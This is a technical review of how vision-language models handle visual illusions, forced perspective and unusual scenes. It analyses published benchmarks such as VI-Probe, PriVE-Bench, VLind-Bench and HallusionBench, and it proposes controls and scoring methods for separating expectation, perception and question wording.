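The most relevant test of nearness used 600 questions about photographs from an existing benchmark, CV-Bench. Each question asks which of two objects is closer to a third. In 80% of cases, the object that was closer in the picture was also closer in the scene. The table gives accuracy, calculated from the published scores, for cases where the picture and the scene agree and for cases where they differ.

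| Model | Picture distance is a good guide | Picture distance misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | nearly 100% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 did no better than chance when picture distance was misleading. The misleading photographs may also be harder in other ways, so these gaps are upper limits on the effect of picture distance. The gaps also concern judgments of distance, and a model could misjudge distance without inferring that two things interact.

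For contact, the evidence from at least one model suggests the opposite. The generated scenes include pairs of blocks that look as if they touch but stand apart, and pairs that touch at a point hidden by a third block. Dan reports that Opus 5.5 recognised only 10% of the hidden contacts. This result and its other scores on the medium-difficulty scenes imply that it correctly rejected all or nearly all of the 30 false contacts. It may just tend to answer that things don't touch, since it also got about 11 of 60 touching questions wrong when the appearance was accurate. Plain blocks also lack the outstretched arms and open hands that suggest an interaction in a photograph.

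Knowing which object is in front is probably not the main difficulty for recent models. The three models in the table above scored 95% to 98% on CV-Bench's questions about which object is nearer the camera. Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026), in *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*, got much lower scores with scenes arranged so that a large object far away and smaller ones nearby looked equally distant. They changed the camera, lighting or objects to add one or two depth cues, then tested twelve models on which object was nearer. The models scored between 47% and 56%, where guessing gives 50%. But those models date from 2023 to 2025, and the pictures leave out most of the cues in an ordinary photograph.

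Judging how far in front an object is seems harder. When Dan asked the three models to draw maps of scenes from above, they mostly put objects in the right depth order but shortened the distances in depth. GPT-5.5's maps nearly copied the objects' positions in the picture. Such a map would place a man much too close to someone standing well behind him, which would make it more believable that the two are touching. However, errors in the maps hardly predicted which questions a model got wrong, so the shortened depth may not be the cause of the wrong answers.

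Depth information seems to get past the image encoder, at least in two small open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. A simple regression, trained on the true positions, accurately recovered the depth of objects from the language model's internal activations. But the maps the same models drew kept only 25% and 31% of the true depth relative to width.

*Action Without Interaction* (2025) found that most video models were near chance at identifying the exact frame in which a hand touches or releases an object. Most also failed completely on control videos that contained hands and objects but no contact. The nearness hypothesis predicts these failures, but asking for the moment of contact also presupposes that contact occurs, which may explain the failures on the control videos.

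All of these are tests of finished models, so even a clear result would not show that the shortcut came from the training photographs.

### VI-Probe and remembered answers

A model may answer a question about a classic illusion from its training data instead of comparing the lines in the image. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, built VI-Probe to test for this. They took 27 classic illusions (11 of size or length, 7 of colour or brightness and 9 of orientation) and altered them at ten strengths so that the well-known answer became false. They also added controls without the parts that cause the illusion. The versions of the Müller-Lyer figure work as follows.

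| Version | Right answer | How it looks to people | Remembered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: equal lines with arrowheads | Equal | Unequal | Equal |
| Altered: unequal lines with arrowheads | Unequal | Unequal, if the change is large enough | Equal |
| Original control: equal lines alone | Equal | Equal | None |
| Altered control: unequal lines alone | Unequal | Unequal, if the change is large enough | None |

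If a model says that the lines in the original are unequal, it has made an illusion error, because its answer follows the appearance. If it says that the clearly unequal lines in the altered drawing are equal, its answer contradicts both the measurements and the appearance. That answer most likely comes from its memory of the original figure, which would make the error one caused by a prior, more like miscounting the wheels of a one-wheeled motorcycle than misreading the two men's hands. The model may instead be unable to detect the difference, which the altered control should reveal.

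Sun and colleagues asked two opposite questions about each picture, such as whether the lines are the same length and whether they are different. A model got credit only if both answers were right. Across all the versions, GPT-5 gave opposite answers in 92% of pairs but got both right in only 61%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to both questions in 47% of pairs, which is contradictory whatever the picture shows. A tester can check relationships the same way, by asking whether two hands are touching and whether they are apart.

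To compare the effect of altering an illusion with the effect of altering its control, the researchers calculated a ratio:

R = |accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered drawings| / |accuracy on original controls − accuracy on altered controls|

They also added 0.001 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

| Model | Original | Altered | Original control | Altered control | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
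| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

The first four models each average about 48% across the first two columns, but they behave quite differently. GPT-5 is the clearest case of recall because it answered about half of the altered controls correctly but almost none of the altered illusions.

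A low R is much harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy fell by only 8 points on the illusions because it was already low on the originals. Haiku did slightly better on the altered drawings than on the originals, but R doesn't show whether accuracy rose or fell. On the controls, GPT-5's accuracy fell from about 70% to 25% as the alterations grew stronger, although a larger difference should be easier to detect. Something other than the size of the difference must have made these pictures hard.

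When Sun and colleagues told the models to ignore prior knowledge and judge the size illusions by "direct visual perception", GPT-5's accuracy rose from 2% to 66% on altered drawings but fell from 98% to 14% on originals. They conclude that GPT-5 can see the differences once it stops relying on memory. The scores support this only weakly, because they add up to 80%, while a model that always answered "different" would total 100% by getting every altered drawing right and every original wrong. The instruction may also have led GPT-5 to report how the lines look, and the equal lines in the originals do look unequal.

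### Pictures that only resemble an illusion

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) had already tested pictures that look like a famous illusion but contain none. One shows an ordinary duck in the style of the ambiguous duck-rabbit drawing. Another has Müller-Lyer arrowheads on lines of obviously different lengths. HallusionBench had used similar pictures as controls, but Ullman made them the main test.

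GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini treated most of the ten look-alikes as illusions, and all or nearly all of them when the question began with "In the following visual illusion". They also reported illusions in some of the plain control pictures. The test used only ten illusions and the author scored the answers himself, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement. It still shows that a correct description of a famous illusion is poor evidence that a model's answer is based on the picture.

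Forced-perspective photographs could have look-alikes too, such as a picture of a tourist who really is holding a small replica of a famous tower. If a model answers that the tower is far away in the background, it has recognised the kind of photograph but misreported what this one shows. It has wrongly denied that the tourist is touching the tower, and a test made up entirely of false contacts would score that denial as correct.

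### How things look and how they are

A question about an illusion can have two right answers. *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a picture in which several cars cover equal areas but stand at different distances. The correct answer to "Which car is the largest?" is that all the cars are the same size if the question is about the image, but that the farthest car is the largest if it is about the scene. An earlier benchmark accepted only the first answer.

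To avoid this ambiguity, they used only abstract drawings and asked separately which circle is bigger and which appears bigger, with instructions explaining the difference. They also tested look-alikes in which the circle that appears bigger really is bigger, and checked a selection of the pictures with 52 people. The table shows how often models and people got both questions right. For each model, the second row covers only the illusions on which that model got both questions right.

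| Pictures | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine illusions | 75% | 61% | 62.5% |
| Look-alikes | 14% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-4o seemed to understand the illusions better than people did until it was tested on the look-alikes. For most of those, both models answered that one circle appears bigger but the two are actually equal, which is the textbook explanation of the genuine illusion. Recalling that explanation may not fully explain Claude 3.5's errors, because it got only 12% of the matching controls right even though they had no surrounding circles. It may generally tend to call two things equal.

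A much larger study from November 2026, *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, separates the two kinds of question in current models. Watanabe (2026) drew 300 new pictures based on 25 illusions and collected 460,800 answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. The eight levels of instruction ranged from making a false statement about the picture, through asking a neutral question and naming the illusion, to giving the true answer. At all but one level, Watanabe asked the models how the picture looks. The table shows how often the models' answers matched the human illusion.

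| Model | Asked for the physical fact | Told the truth, then asked how it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, thinking off | 13% | 71% |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking on | 3% | 81% |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% |

The wording of the question therefore mattered far more than knowledge of the truth. The high figures on the right could still come from a habit, such as always naming the top line. To check for this, Watanabe also reversed the parts of each drawing that cause the illusion. For questions with two sides to choose from, this moves the illusion to the other side. The study then calculated:

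D = answers naming the illusion's side / all answers naming a side

A fixed preference for one side gives a D of 0.5. After being told the true answer, Sonnet with thinking had a D of 0.85, so its answers followed the drawing. Haiku without thinking had a D of 0.55, so its 71% is little evidence of an illusion.

The models still gave some of their answers by recognizing the figure. In the Kanizsa figure, notched discs create the impression of a triangle that isn't there. When the notches faced outwards, which removes the effect, the models still reported a triangle at least 90% of the time. Watanabe notes that the models may also have learned how people describe these figures. The study differs from VI-Probe in keeping the compared lines equal in both the normal and the reversed drawings. Real differences of 10% appear only in the controls, and the models detected them almost every time in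 three of the four settings. It is still unknown whether these newer models would wrongly recall "equal" for an unequal Müller-Lyer figure.

Questions about aligned photographs need the same care. Anyone going along with the photographer's joke would answer "yes" to "Is the man holding the tower?", and captions for such pictures probably often describe the scene that way. "In the actual scene, is the man's hand touching the tower?" is less ambiguous. Adding "Does it look as if he is touching it?" tests whether the model distinguishes appearance from actual contact, since the right answers are "no" and "yes" respectively. A model that answers "no" to both may have missed the illusion.

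### Changing the picture to remove the illusion

The computer vision conference CVPR held a challenge in 2026 on 630 drawings of classic illusions, some original and some altered. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took second place, with 90.5% accuracy and no training. Its accuracy was 98.6% on the originals and 82.4% on the altered drawings.

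The program identifies the type of illusion from keywords in the question and edits the picture accordingly. To compare the sizes of discs, it removes the surroundings, mirrors one half of the picture and lays it over the other, so that any difference in size appears as a ring. To check whether two line segments are aligned, it fits a line to one and extends it towards the other. Claude Opus 4.6 then answers the question five times, and the majority answer is final.

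Simple editing and a simple prompt scored 56.7% on the full test. Better editing, with reference lines and highlighted regions, raised this to 73.1%, and detailed prompts and voting raised it to 90.5%. Detailed prompts and voting were introduced together, so their separate effects are unknown. Some prompts also favoured the well-known answer. One told the model to answer "not equal" only if the difference was "truly dramatic", which helps with original images and hurts with subtly altered ones.

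The paper also compares the method with simpler ones on 63 drawings that people had labelled. The full method scored 98.4%, against 62.7% for the unaided model. But the percentages for the simpler methods correspond to whole numbers of drawings out of 51, not 63, so the methods may not have been tested on the same drawings.

The result is good evidence that a model can answer correctly once the edit makes the difference obvious, but weak evidence that it perceives the original drawing well. The edits also do not work for forced perspective, because laying one man's hand over another's would not show the distance between them. The closest equivalent is to give the model the scene's layout. In the CueClash tests, an overhead map of the scene reduced the three models' reliance on the picture by 17 to 30 percentage points. A depth map, which records each point's distance from the camera, reduced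 it by only 4 to 8 points.

### Illusions in real photographs

Illusion-Reasoning, published in July 2026, is closer to Wu and colleagues' illusion items because it uses photographs. In *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) collected 650 unedited pictures by searching the web for real-world optical illusions. Three people independently recorded their first impression of each picture, and the researchers kept only the pictures that produced the expected mistake. That step is worth copying because a picture can't be used to test for an illusion if nobody misreads it.

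The benchmark has over 3,000 questions. About two fifths are yes-or-no questions about an object or attribute, two fifths ask for a description, and one fifth ask why the illusion occurs. GPT-4o judged the answers, and its judgments matched people's on 99% of a sample of 200. The "spatial" column covers illusions caused by perspective, distance, arrangement or one object hiding another, so aligned photographs belong there.

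| Model | All illusions | Spatial |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.4% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 57.3% | 58.1% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 47.5% | 45.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 33.3% | 25.4% |

On the yes/no questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65% and GPT-5.5 scored 64%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Letting the models reason before answering raised both scores to 68% but lowered Qwen3.5's from 68% to 65%.

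The scores show that the pictures are hard, but we can't tell whether the illusion is the reason because there are no ordinary versions of the same scenes for comparison. The spatial category also mixes false contacts with misjudged sizes and positions. Zhao and colleagues chose photographs to avoid the memorised answers that affect classic drawings, but as with other striking pictures from the web, a model may have trained on them together with an explanation.

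Asking models for a free description was a poor way to detect illusion errors. Roughly 30% to 60% of the descriptions, depending on the model, favoured neither the illusion nor the truth, and most of these left out the misleading part of the picture.

### Building one forced-perspective item

A tester who builds the scene knows the true distances and can change one thing at a time. The relationship the image appears to show should be plausible, such as a woman touching a lamp rather than a giant holding a tower.

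In the aligned version, the woman stands 4 metres from the camera with one arm stretched out sideways, and a floor lamp stands 6 metres from the camera. The camera is at the height of her hand and the lampshade, say 1.4 metres. The lamp is just far enough to the side that the edge of its shade meets her fingertips in the picture, though the hand and lamp are really about 2 metres apart.

For the shifted version, slide the lamp 25 centimetres farther from her hand, at the same distance from the camera. The resulting gap in the picture is:

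gap in pixels = focal length in pixels × sideways movement / distance from the camera

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, this is 1,000 × 0.25 / 6, or about 42 pixels. The woman, the camera and the lamp's apparent size stay the same, and she is not touching the lamp in either version. A third picture, with the lamp brought forward until she touches it, identifies models that always output "no".

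The picture must also show enough for a person to find the right answer. On a level floor, the base of the lamp will be about 117 pixels higher in the picture than the woman's feet, so both should stay in view. A few people should confirm that she seems to be touching the lamp at first glance and that they can tell she isn't on a careful look.

The tester then asks two questions in separate conversations: "In the actual scene, is the woman touching the lamp?" and "Which is nearer the camera, the woman or the lamp?" The depth question should not offer "not sure" as an answer, because models almost always chose it in Liu and colleagues' depth-order test.

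| Aligned: touching? | Shifted: touching? | Aligned: which is nearer? | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Woman | The model has read the scene correctly |
| Yes | No | Lamp | An illusion error that involves misread depth |
| Yes | No | Woman | An illusion error despite the right depth order, from a nearness shortcut or from underestimating the distance |
| Yes | Yes | Either | An expectation that people touch what they reach for, or a yes bias |
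| No | No | Lamp | A right answer that does not come from reading the depth |

A model that guesses will get the depth question right half the time, so the pattern has to hold over many scenes. The lamp should be nearer than the person in half of them, because otherwise a model that always names the person would seem to understand depth.

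## Adding controls that separate expectation, perception and wording

If a model describes a man pushing his bike as riding it, the error could come from an expectation that men with bikes ride them, from a misreading of the picture, or from the wording of the question. A control changes one of these possible causes and keeps the others fixed. Researchers developed most of the controls below for objects, attributes and counts, so a tester has to adapt them to relationships.

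### Removing the picture

A blind test repeats a question without its picture. The tester asks "Is the man riding the bike?" with the photograph of the man pushing it, then asks again in a new conversation with the photograph removed or replaced by noise.

| With the picture | Without it | What the two answers rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | That the question alone caused the error |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing, since an expectation, a yes bias or a misreading would all fit |
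| No | Yes | That the expectation was too strong for the picture to overturn |
| No | No | Nothing, since the model may have ignored the picture |

The first row does not rule out an expectation that arises only when the model recognises something in the picture, such as the hair dryer.

In a blind test, Lin and colleagues replaced every ContraSense picture with noise, and models still scored 95% on the ordinary pictures. Guessing would have given 20%. The models did far worse on the odd pictures. The test used one question per picture. Models had to choose the description that fit the scene for each odd picture, and answer a commonsense question instead for each ordinary one.

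A model that could not see would therefore answer nearly all of these ordinary questions correctly. Lin and colleagues attribute this to co-occurrence in the training data, but the type of question may explain much of it, since nobody needs to see a particular chair to know what chairs are for. The result is strong evidence that commonsense questions are a poor test of vision, but weaker evidence about questions on ordinary pictures in general.

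Other benchmarks vary widely in how often models can answer correctly without the picture. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about diagrams, and 51.2% on the expert-level benchmark MMMU. It distinguishes two causes: wording or answer options that leave only one plausible answer, and questions that general knowledge can settle. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 540 pictures and their questions from 21 public benchmarks. The models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly with the pictures, but only 5% to 9% without them. Questions about ordinary pictures can therefore require looking at them, but each benchmark needs its own blind test. None of these figures is specific to relationships.

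A low blind score is ambiguous too, because a model may have an expectation and decline to state it. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), GPT-5.5 returned empty output for 79% of the questions when given no picture and for 38% when given one. A tester should ask for a definite choice and count refusals and empty answers separately.

Pooling models causes the opposite problem. In the same study, at least one of five models answered 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46%) correctly without the picture. Random guessing, rather than prior knowledge, could produce a total that high, because 2,280 of the questions were multiple-choice and 536 were yes/no. If each multiple-choice question had four options, five models guessing at random would produce at least one right answer on about 2,260 of these questions.

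*HumanVQA* (2026) tested models without the picture, giving them only the question and its options. Models that cannot run without an image received a plain grey one of the original size. The accuracy of GPT-6-Luna, which received only text, fell from 88% to 54%. The researchers then repeated their main analysis using only the items each model had missed without the picture, much as ViSiP-Bench does. A relationship test could restrict its analysis in the same way.

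### Changing the words and the options

The reverse of a blind test keeps the picture and removes the question. In the Polish benchmark paper *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), models in this test still received the answer options for multiple-choice items. For yes/no items, they received only the picture and an instruction to answer "yes" or "no".

The yes/no version is useful for relationship tests because it gives the model no relationship to accept or reject. If the model still answers "yes" to most pictures, it has a yes bias that does not depend on any particular claim. The multiple-choice version is harder to interpret because the model can guess the question from the picture and the options, such as a man pushing a bike with the options "riding it" and "pushing it". Removing both the picture and the question is a better way to test whether the options alone reveal the correct answer.

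The position of an option can also affect the answer, as ContraSense's excess of A answers suggests. On a scale where 1 means no preference, GPT-4.1 scored 1.28 for the first position and 0.63 for the last. If the common-sense answer often comes first, a preference for that position will look like reliance on common sense. Asking each item five times, rotating the options one place each time, puts both the right answer and the common-sense answer in every position once.

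Varying a question's wording without changing its content is harder. Singla and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions for each picture, and describe phrasing as the variable they controlled. The model's accuracy fell from 74% on the original questions to 36% on those it had written from the picture alone. But the new questions asked about different and often harder things. Human reviewers also had to correct 43% of the answers in the picture-only set, compared with 12% to 22% in the other three. The drop therefore combines the effects of wording and difficulty.

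The tester can ask about the same relationship twice, changing only the wording. "Is the man riding the bike?" and "Is it true that the man is riding the bike?" have the same correct answer. If the model's answer changes between them, the error is at least partly due to wording.

### Pairing ordinary and altered pictures

A matched pair keeps the question fixed and changes the relevant detail in the picture. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PriVE-Bench, built from 722 ordinary pictures and 1,469 altered versions. The alterations remove expected parts, change counts, rearrange logos, change properties of common objects, or paste the tumour from one type of brain scan into another. Each altered picture has yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

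The researchers label every answer to an altered picture as correct, biased or other. A biased answer would be right for an ordinary picture, and "other" covers vague or irrelevant answers. The researchers also test two extra views of the altered detail. A crop magnifies the detail and cuts away most of its surroundings, while a zoom panel adds an enlarged view beside the full picture. The last two columns give the change in accuracy on altered pictures, in percentage points.

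| Model | Ordinary, correct | Altered, correct | Altered, biased | Crop | Zoom panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% | 51.3% | +4.5 | +4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | +10.1 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.3% | 31.6% | 66.2% | −2.5 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.7% | 40.3% | 58.8% | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.8% | 27.5% | 68.6% | −2.4 | +0.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 73.1% | 37.5% | 59.7% | −5.7 | −8.3 |
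| Gemma-3-12B | 60.9% | 39.7% | 53.9% | −7.2 | −5.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 68.2% | 30.5% | 61.1% | −1.6 | −0.7 |

The scores on ordinary pictures show that the questions can be answered. They don't show that a model can see the detail, because a model that ignored the pictures and gave the usual answer would also score well. A model has to get both members of a pair right to show that it responds to the difference.

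The large share of biased answers is weaker evidence of expectation than it seems. On a yes/no question, any definite wrong answer counts as biased, even if the model was guessing. The open-ended questions avoid this problem, but the published tables combine all three formats. The prompts also mention the usual fact before asking about the picture, so PriVE-Bench tests whether models resist a stated expectation. Models might do better with neutral wording.

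Expectation does not explain every result either. GPT-5 got 85% of the altered common objects right but only 73% of the ordinary ones. A model relying on expectation would do better on the ordinary objects.

Crops raised the two closed models' accuracy by 7 points on average, and zoom panels raised it by 8. The six open models lost 4 and 3 points. If a crop corrects an error, poor access to the detail was part of the cause. An error that remains may come from expectation, or from the model handling crops badly. The open models' losses suggest that they did handle them badly, since a clearer view should not by itself lower accuracy. Sun and colleagues could have tested this by using the same views on ordinary pictures, but they used them only on altered ones. Two closed models are too few to show that being closed matters, and the difference could be due to size, since the open models have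 at most 38 billion parameters.

Sun and colleagues chose the regions to magnify in advance, so the gains do not show that a model could find the right detail itself. When they showed the ordinary and altered pictures together, seven of the eight models improved overall, but accuracy on missing parts fell by 17 points on average. The complete object may have biased the models toward what is usually there.

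PriVE-Bench has no category for relationships, but crops could help separate the three kinds. In the hair dryer picture, a crop around the dryer and the hair should make it easier to see that the woman is not using the dryer. In the forced-perspective scene, a crop around the woman's fingers and the lampshade would remove her feet and the base of the lamp, which show how far apart the woman and the lamp are. Cropping should therefore reduce the co-occurrence error but leave the illusion error in place or make it worse. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction.

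### Asking in stages

A model can fail on an altered picture because it does not recognise the objects, or pass because it never learned the usual fact. *VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) checks for both before testing for reliance on expectation. Its example is a picture of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword instead of a torch. At each stage the model judges two statements, one true and one false.

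| Stage | What the model receives | Statements | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Ordinary picture, with an instruction to use common sense | The statue holds a torch; it holds a sword | The model does not know the usual fact |
| Objects | Altered picture | The statue is there; an umbrella is there | It does not recognise the main object |
| Text | Altered picture and a sentence stating that the statue holds a sword | It holds a sword; it holds a torch | It rejects unusual facts even when the text states them |
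| Picture | Altered picture alone | It holds a sword; it holds a torch | It relies on expectation, provided that it passed the other stages |

A model passes a stage only if it judges both statements correctly. Always answering "true" therefore scores zero, and random guessing passes 25% of the time. The final score covers only the items that the model passed at every earlier stage:

final score = items passed at all four stages / items passed at the first three

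If a model passes the first three stages on 60 of 100 items and the fourth on 45 of those 60, its final score is 75%. The score excludes the other 40 items because a failure on them could have another cause.

The benchmark has 302 such facts and 2,576 pictures. The models below date from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Knowledge | Objects | Text | Final score | Picture stage, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
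| GPT-4o | 93.0% | 96.0% | 96.8% | 89.8% | 89.4% |
| OmniLMM-12B | 88.1% | 97.7% | 78.6% | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-72B | 94.4% | 95.7% | 76.1% | 58.6% | 46.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 59.9% | 92.1% | 40.9% | 42.0% | 20.9% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 58.6% | 73.5% | 28.2% | 14.6% | 21.0% |

LLaVA-1.5-13B has a final score of 42.0% and InstructBLIP-7B has 14.6%. Plain accuracy does not show this difference, since the two models look equally bad in the last column, where both score below random guessing. But the final scores are based on different sets of items. By calculation, LLaVA-1.5-13B passed both the knowledge and text stages on 74 of the 302 facts, and InstructBLIP-7B on 50. A weak model may also reach the final stage mostly on easy items, which would inflate its score.

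The smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored zero on every stage. The simplest explanation is that it gave the same answer to both statements each time, which is easy to detect when both judgments must be right.

Lee and colleagues kept the picture in the text stage because they could not find a good substitute. They tried single-colour images and pictures of the text, but neither worked, and some proprietary models returned errors. The same could happen in a blind test that uses grey or noise images, so it is worth checking that a model responds to them normally.

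The object stage is too easy to test whether a model can perceive relationships. A model that recognises the Statue of Liberty and correctly denies that there is an umbrella may still be unable to see what the statue is holding. A model may also recognise a man and a horse but not see which is on top. Its wrong answer at the final stage would then count as reliance on expectation, when it had actually misread the relationship.

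The tester could fix this by adding a stage before the picture of a horse on a man's back. This stage would show a large sack on a man's back in the same pose and ask whether the sack is on the man or the man is on the sack. If the model answers correctly but reverses the horse and the man, general trouble with "on" is a poor explanation. A sack is also a familiar thing to carry, so the tester should include arrangements that are about equally familiar either way round, such as a red box on a blue box.

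Newer studies do not always keep the stages. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* used only VLind-Bench's final statements and reported plain accuracy, which was 75.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 81.4% for Qwen3-VL-32B. Guessing would give 50%, because each statement counts separately. These scores can't be compared with the final scores in the table.

### Asking the same question several times

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so one question can receive different answers. *Debias in Text*, from August 2026, uses this variation to test whether models detect evidence that they fail to report. For each exception in CDH-Bench's multiple-choice set, the researchers collected eight answers with step-by-step reasoning from each of three open models. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness, to 1.0.

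They used two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right, and prior-lock@k is the chance that all k give the common-sense answer. If n answers to an item include c right ones and p common-sense ones, then

pass@k = average over items of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

prior-lock@k = average over items of C(p, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

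In one of the study's examples, a chair floats above a rug. About seven in eight answers put the chair on the floor, and the rest correctly say it is floating. A sample of eight answers with that split has n = 8, c = 1 and p = 7. Pass@1 is then 12.5% and prior-lock@1 is 87.5%. Pass@4 and prior-lock@4 are both 50%, because C(7, 4)/C(8, 4) = 35/70. Pass@8 is 100% and prior-lock@8 is 0%.

Across the three models, pass@k rose by 15 to 22 points as the number of draws increased from one to eight, while prior-lock@k fell by 14 to 18 points. The researchers conclude that the models have access to the right evidence but that their expectations suppress it.

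More draws help a random answerer too, however. The table shows what would happen with four options if the answerer never used the picture.

| Answerer | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Prior-lock@1 | Prior-lock@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses evenly among the four options | 25% | 90% | 25% | 0% |
| Chooses common sense half the time, otherwise evenly among the rest | 17% | 77% | 50% | under 1% |
| Always chooses common sense | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

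The answerer in the middle row gains 60 points on pass@k and loses 50 on prior-lock@k. If a model behaved like this on 25% to 37% of the items and always gave the same answer on the rest, its pass@k would rise by 15 to 22 points and its prior-lock@k would fall by 12 to 18. A model could therefore match the study's results almost exactly without using any evidence from the picture. The models may well have seen the exceptions, but these two measures can't show it.

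Repeating the eight draws without the picture would be a better test. If pass@k rises just as much, the extra right answers are probably guesses. The tester can also check how many of the answers that depart from common sense are right. With four options, a guesser would get only a third of those right. If eight draws give five common-sense answers and three right ones, and this pattern holds across many items, the picture must have some influence.

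The study's follow-up has the same weakness. Qwen3-VL-8B, taking its most probable answer each time, got 132 of 285 exceptions wrong. It chose the common-sense option in 109 of those errors (83%), against the 33% expected if errors were evenly spread, so expectation clearly shaped them. The researchers then asked the 132 questions again, telling the model to first describe what it saw, "even if it is unusual or contradicts common sense". This corrected 35 answers, while random guessing would have corrected about 33. They did not repeat the 153 questions the model had answered correctly, so the prompt may also have turned some right answers into wrong ones.

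A training experiment in the same paper is much better evidence. It trained only the language-model part of Qwen3-VL-8B, using written descriptions of odd scenes without pictures. Accuracy on CDH-Bench's multiple-choice exceptions rose from 54.7% to 67.3%, while accuracy on the ordinary pictures from CDH-Bench and VLind-Bench changed by no more than 0.3 points. A model that had merely learned to prefer strange answers would have got worse on the ordinary pictures. The image encoder had not changed, so its output must already have contained the evidence behind many of the newly correct answers.

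The gain was larger still on CAIT, a set of pictures that reverse who does what to whom, such as a bear cub bottle-feeding a zookeeper. Accuracy rose from 70.5% to 87.5%, where guessing gives 50%. This is the result closest to relationship hallucination, but the paper gives no scores for ordinary versions of those pictures, so a preference for strange captions could account for some of the improvement.

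### HallusionBench and its successors

*HallusionBench* was an early attempt to diagnose errors with control pairs. It has 346 images, 181 of them edited by hand, and 1,129 yes/no questions arranged in 455 control pairs. Some questions need a picture, such as whether two circles are the same size, and their pairs compare an original picture with an edited one. A model can answer the others from general knowledge, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, and their pairs start with a version that has no picture.

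GPT-4 marked each answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The benchmark then assigned failures by a decision tree based on these principles:

- If a model gives a definite but wrong answer without a picture, the error is a language hallucination.
- If it answers the original correctly and gives the same answer after an edit that makes it wrong, the error is also a language hallucination.
- If it misreads or is uncertain about a picture, the error may be a visual illusion.
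- If the evidence does not point clearly to either, the failure is mixed or uncertain.

The benchmark counted "uncertain" as a correct answer to questions asked without a picture, so that models were not penalised for not guessing.

The rule about unchanged answers is the least reliable. In one pair, two yellow lines are the same length in the original, and an edit makes one longer. GPT-4V answered that they were equal both times, which counts as a language hallucination, but it may not have detected the edit. VI-Probe uses plain lines to check for this.

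Guessing would also produce apparent diagnoses. When the two right answers in a pair are opposite, a model that guesses at random fails three quarters of the pairs. In a third of those failures, it answers the original correctly and then repeats that answer, which would be classed under the rule as a language hallucination. Human marking attributed 22% of GPT-4V's failures to language, 46% to vision and 32% to a mixture, but such percentages mean little for weaker models. When the benchmark required a question to be answered correctly for every version of its picture, random answers scored 15.6%. GPT-4V scored 31.4% and Claude 3 scored 21.8%, while the other 13 models scored below random.

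Later benchmarks have taken over parts of HallusionBench's role. PriVE-Bench defines the biased answer for every item in advance, so testers don't have to infer it from an unchanged response. VLind-Bench checks knowledge and object recognition before attributing an error to expectation. HallusionBench now also serves as a general test of visual ability. *Debias in Text* used it to check that training had done no harm, and reported 74.8% accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B before training and 74.6% afterwards.

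## Scoring the answers and knowing how many are enough

Controls are of little use if a test has too few items to distinguish a real weakness from bad luck. In the first tests of counterfactual and illusion hallucinations, for example, Wu and colleagues used only about 20 pictures for the two kinds together. They published percentages without counts. The R-Bench counts, rates, probabilities and intervals below are new calculations from their published scores.

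### The counts behind the percentages

| Model | Counterfactual | Illusion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.36% (4/11) | 0% (0/8) | 21.05% (4/19) |
| InstructBLIP | 9.09% (1/11) | 25% (2/8) | 15.79% (3/19) |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 27.27% (3/11) | 0% (0/8) | 15.79% (3/19) |
| Qwen-VL | 50% (6/12) | 0% (0/8) | 30% (6/20) |

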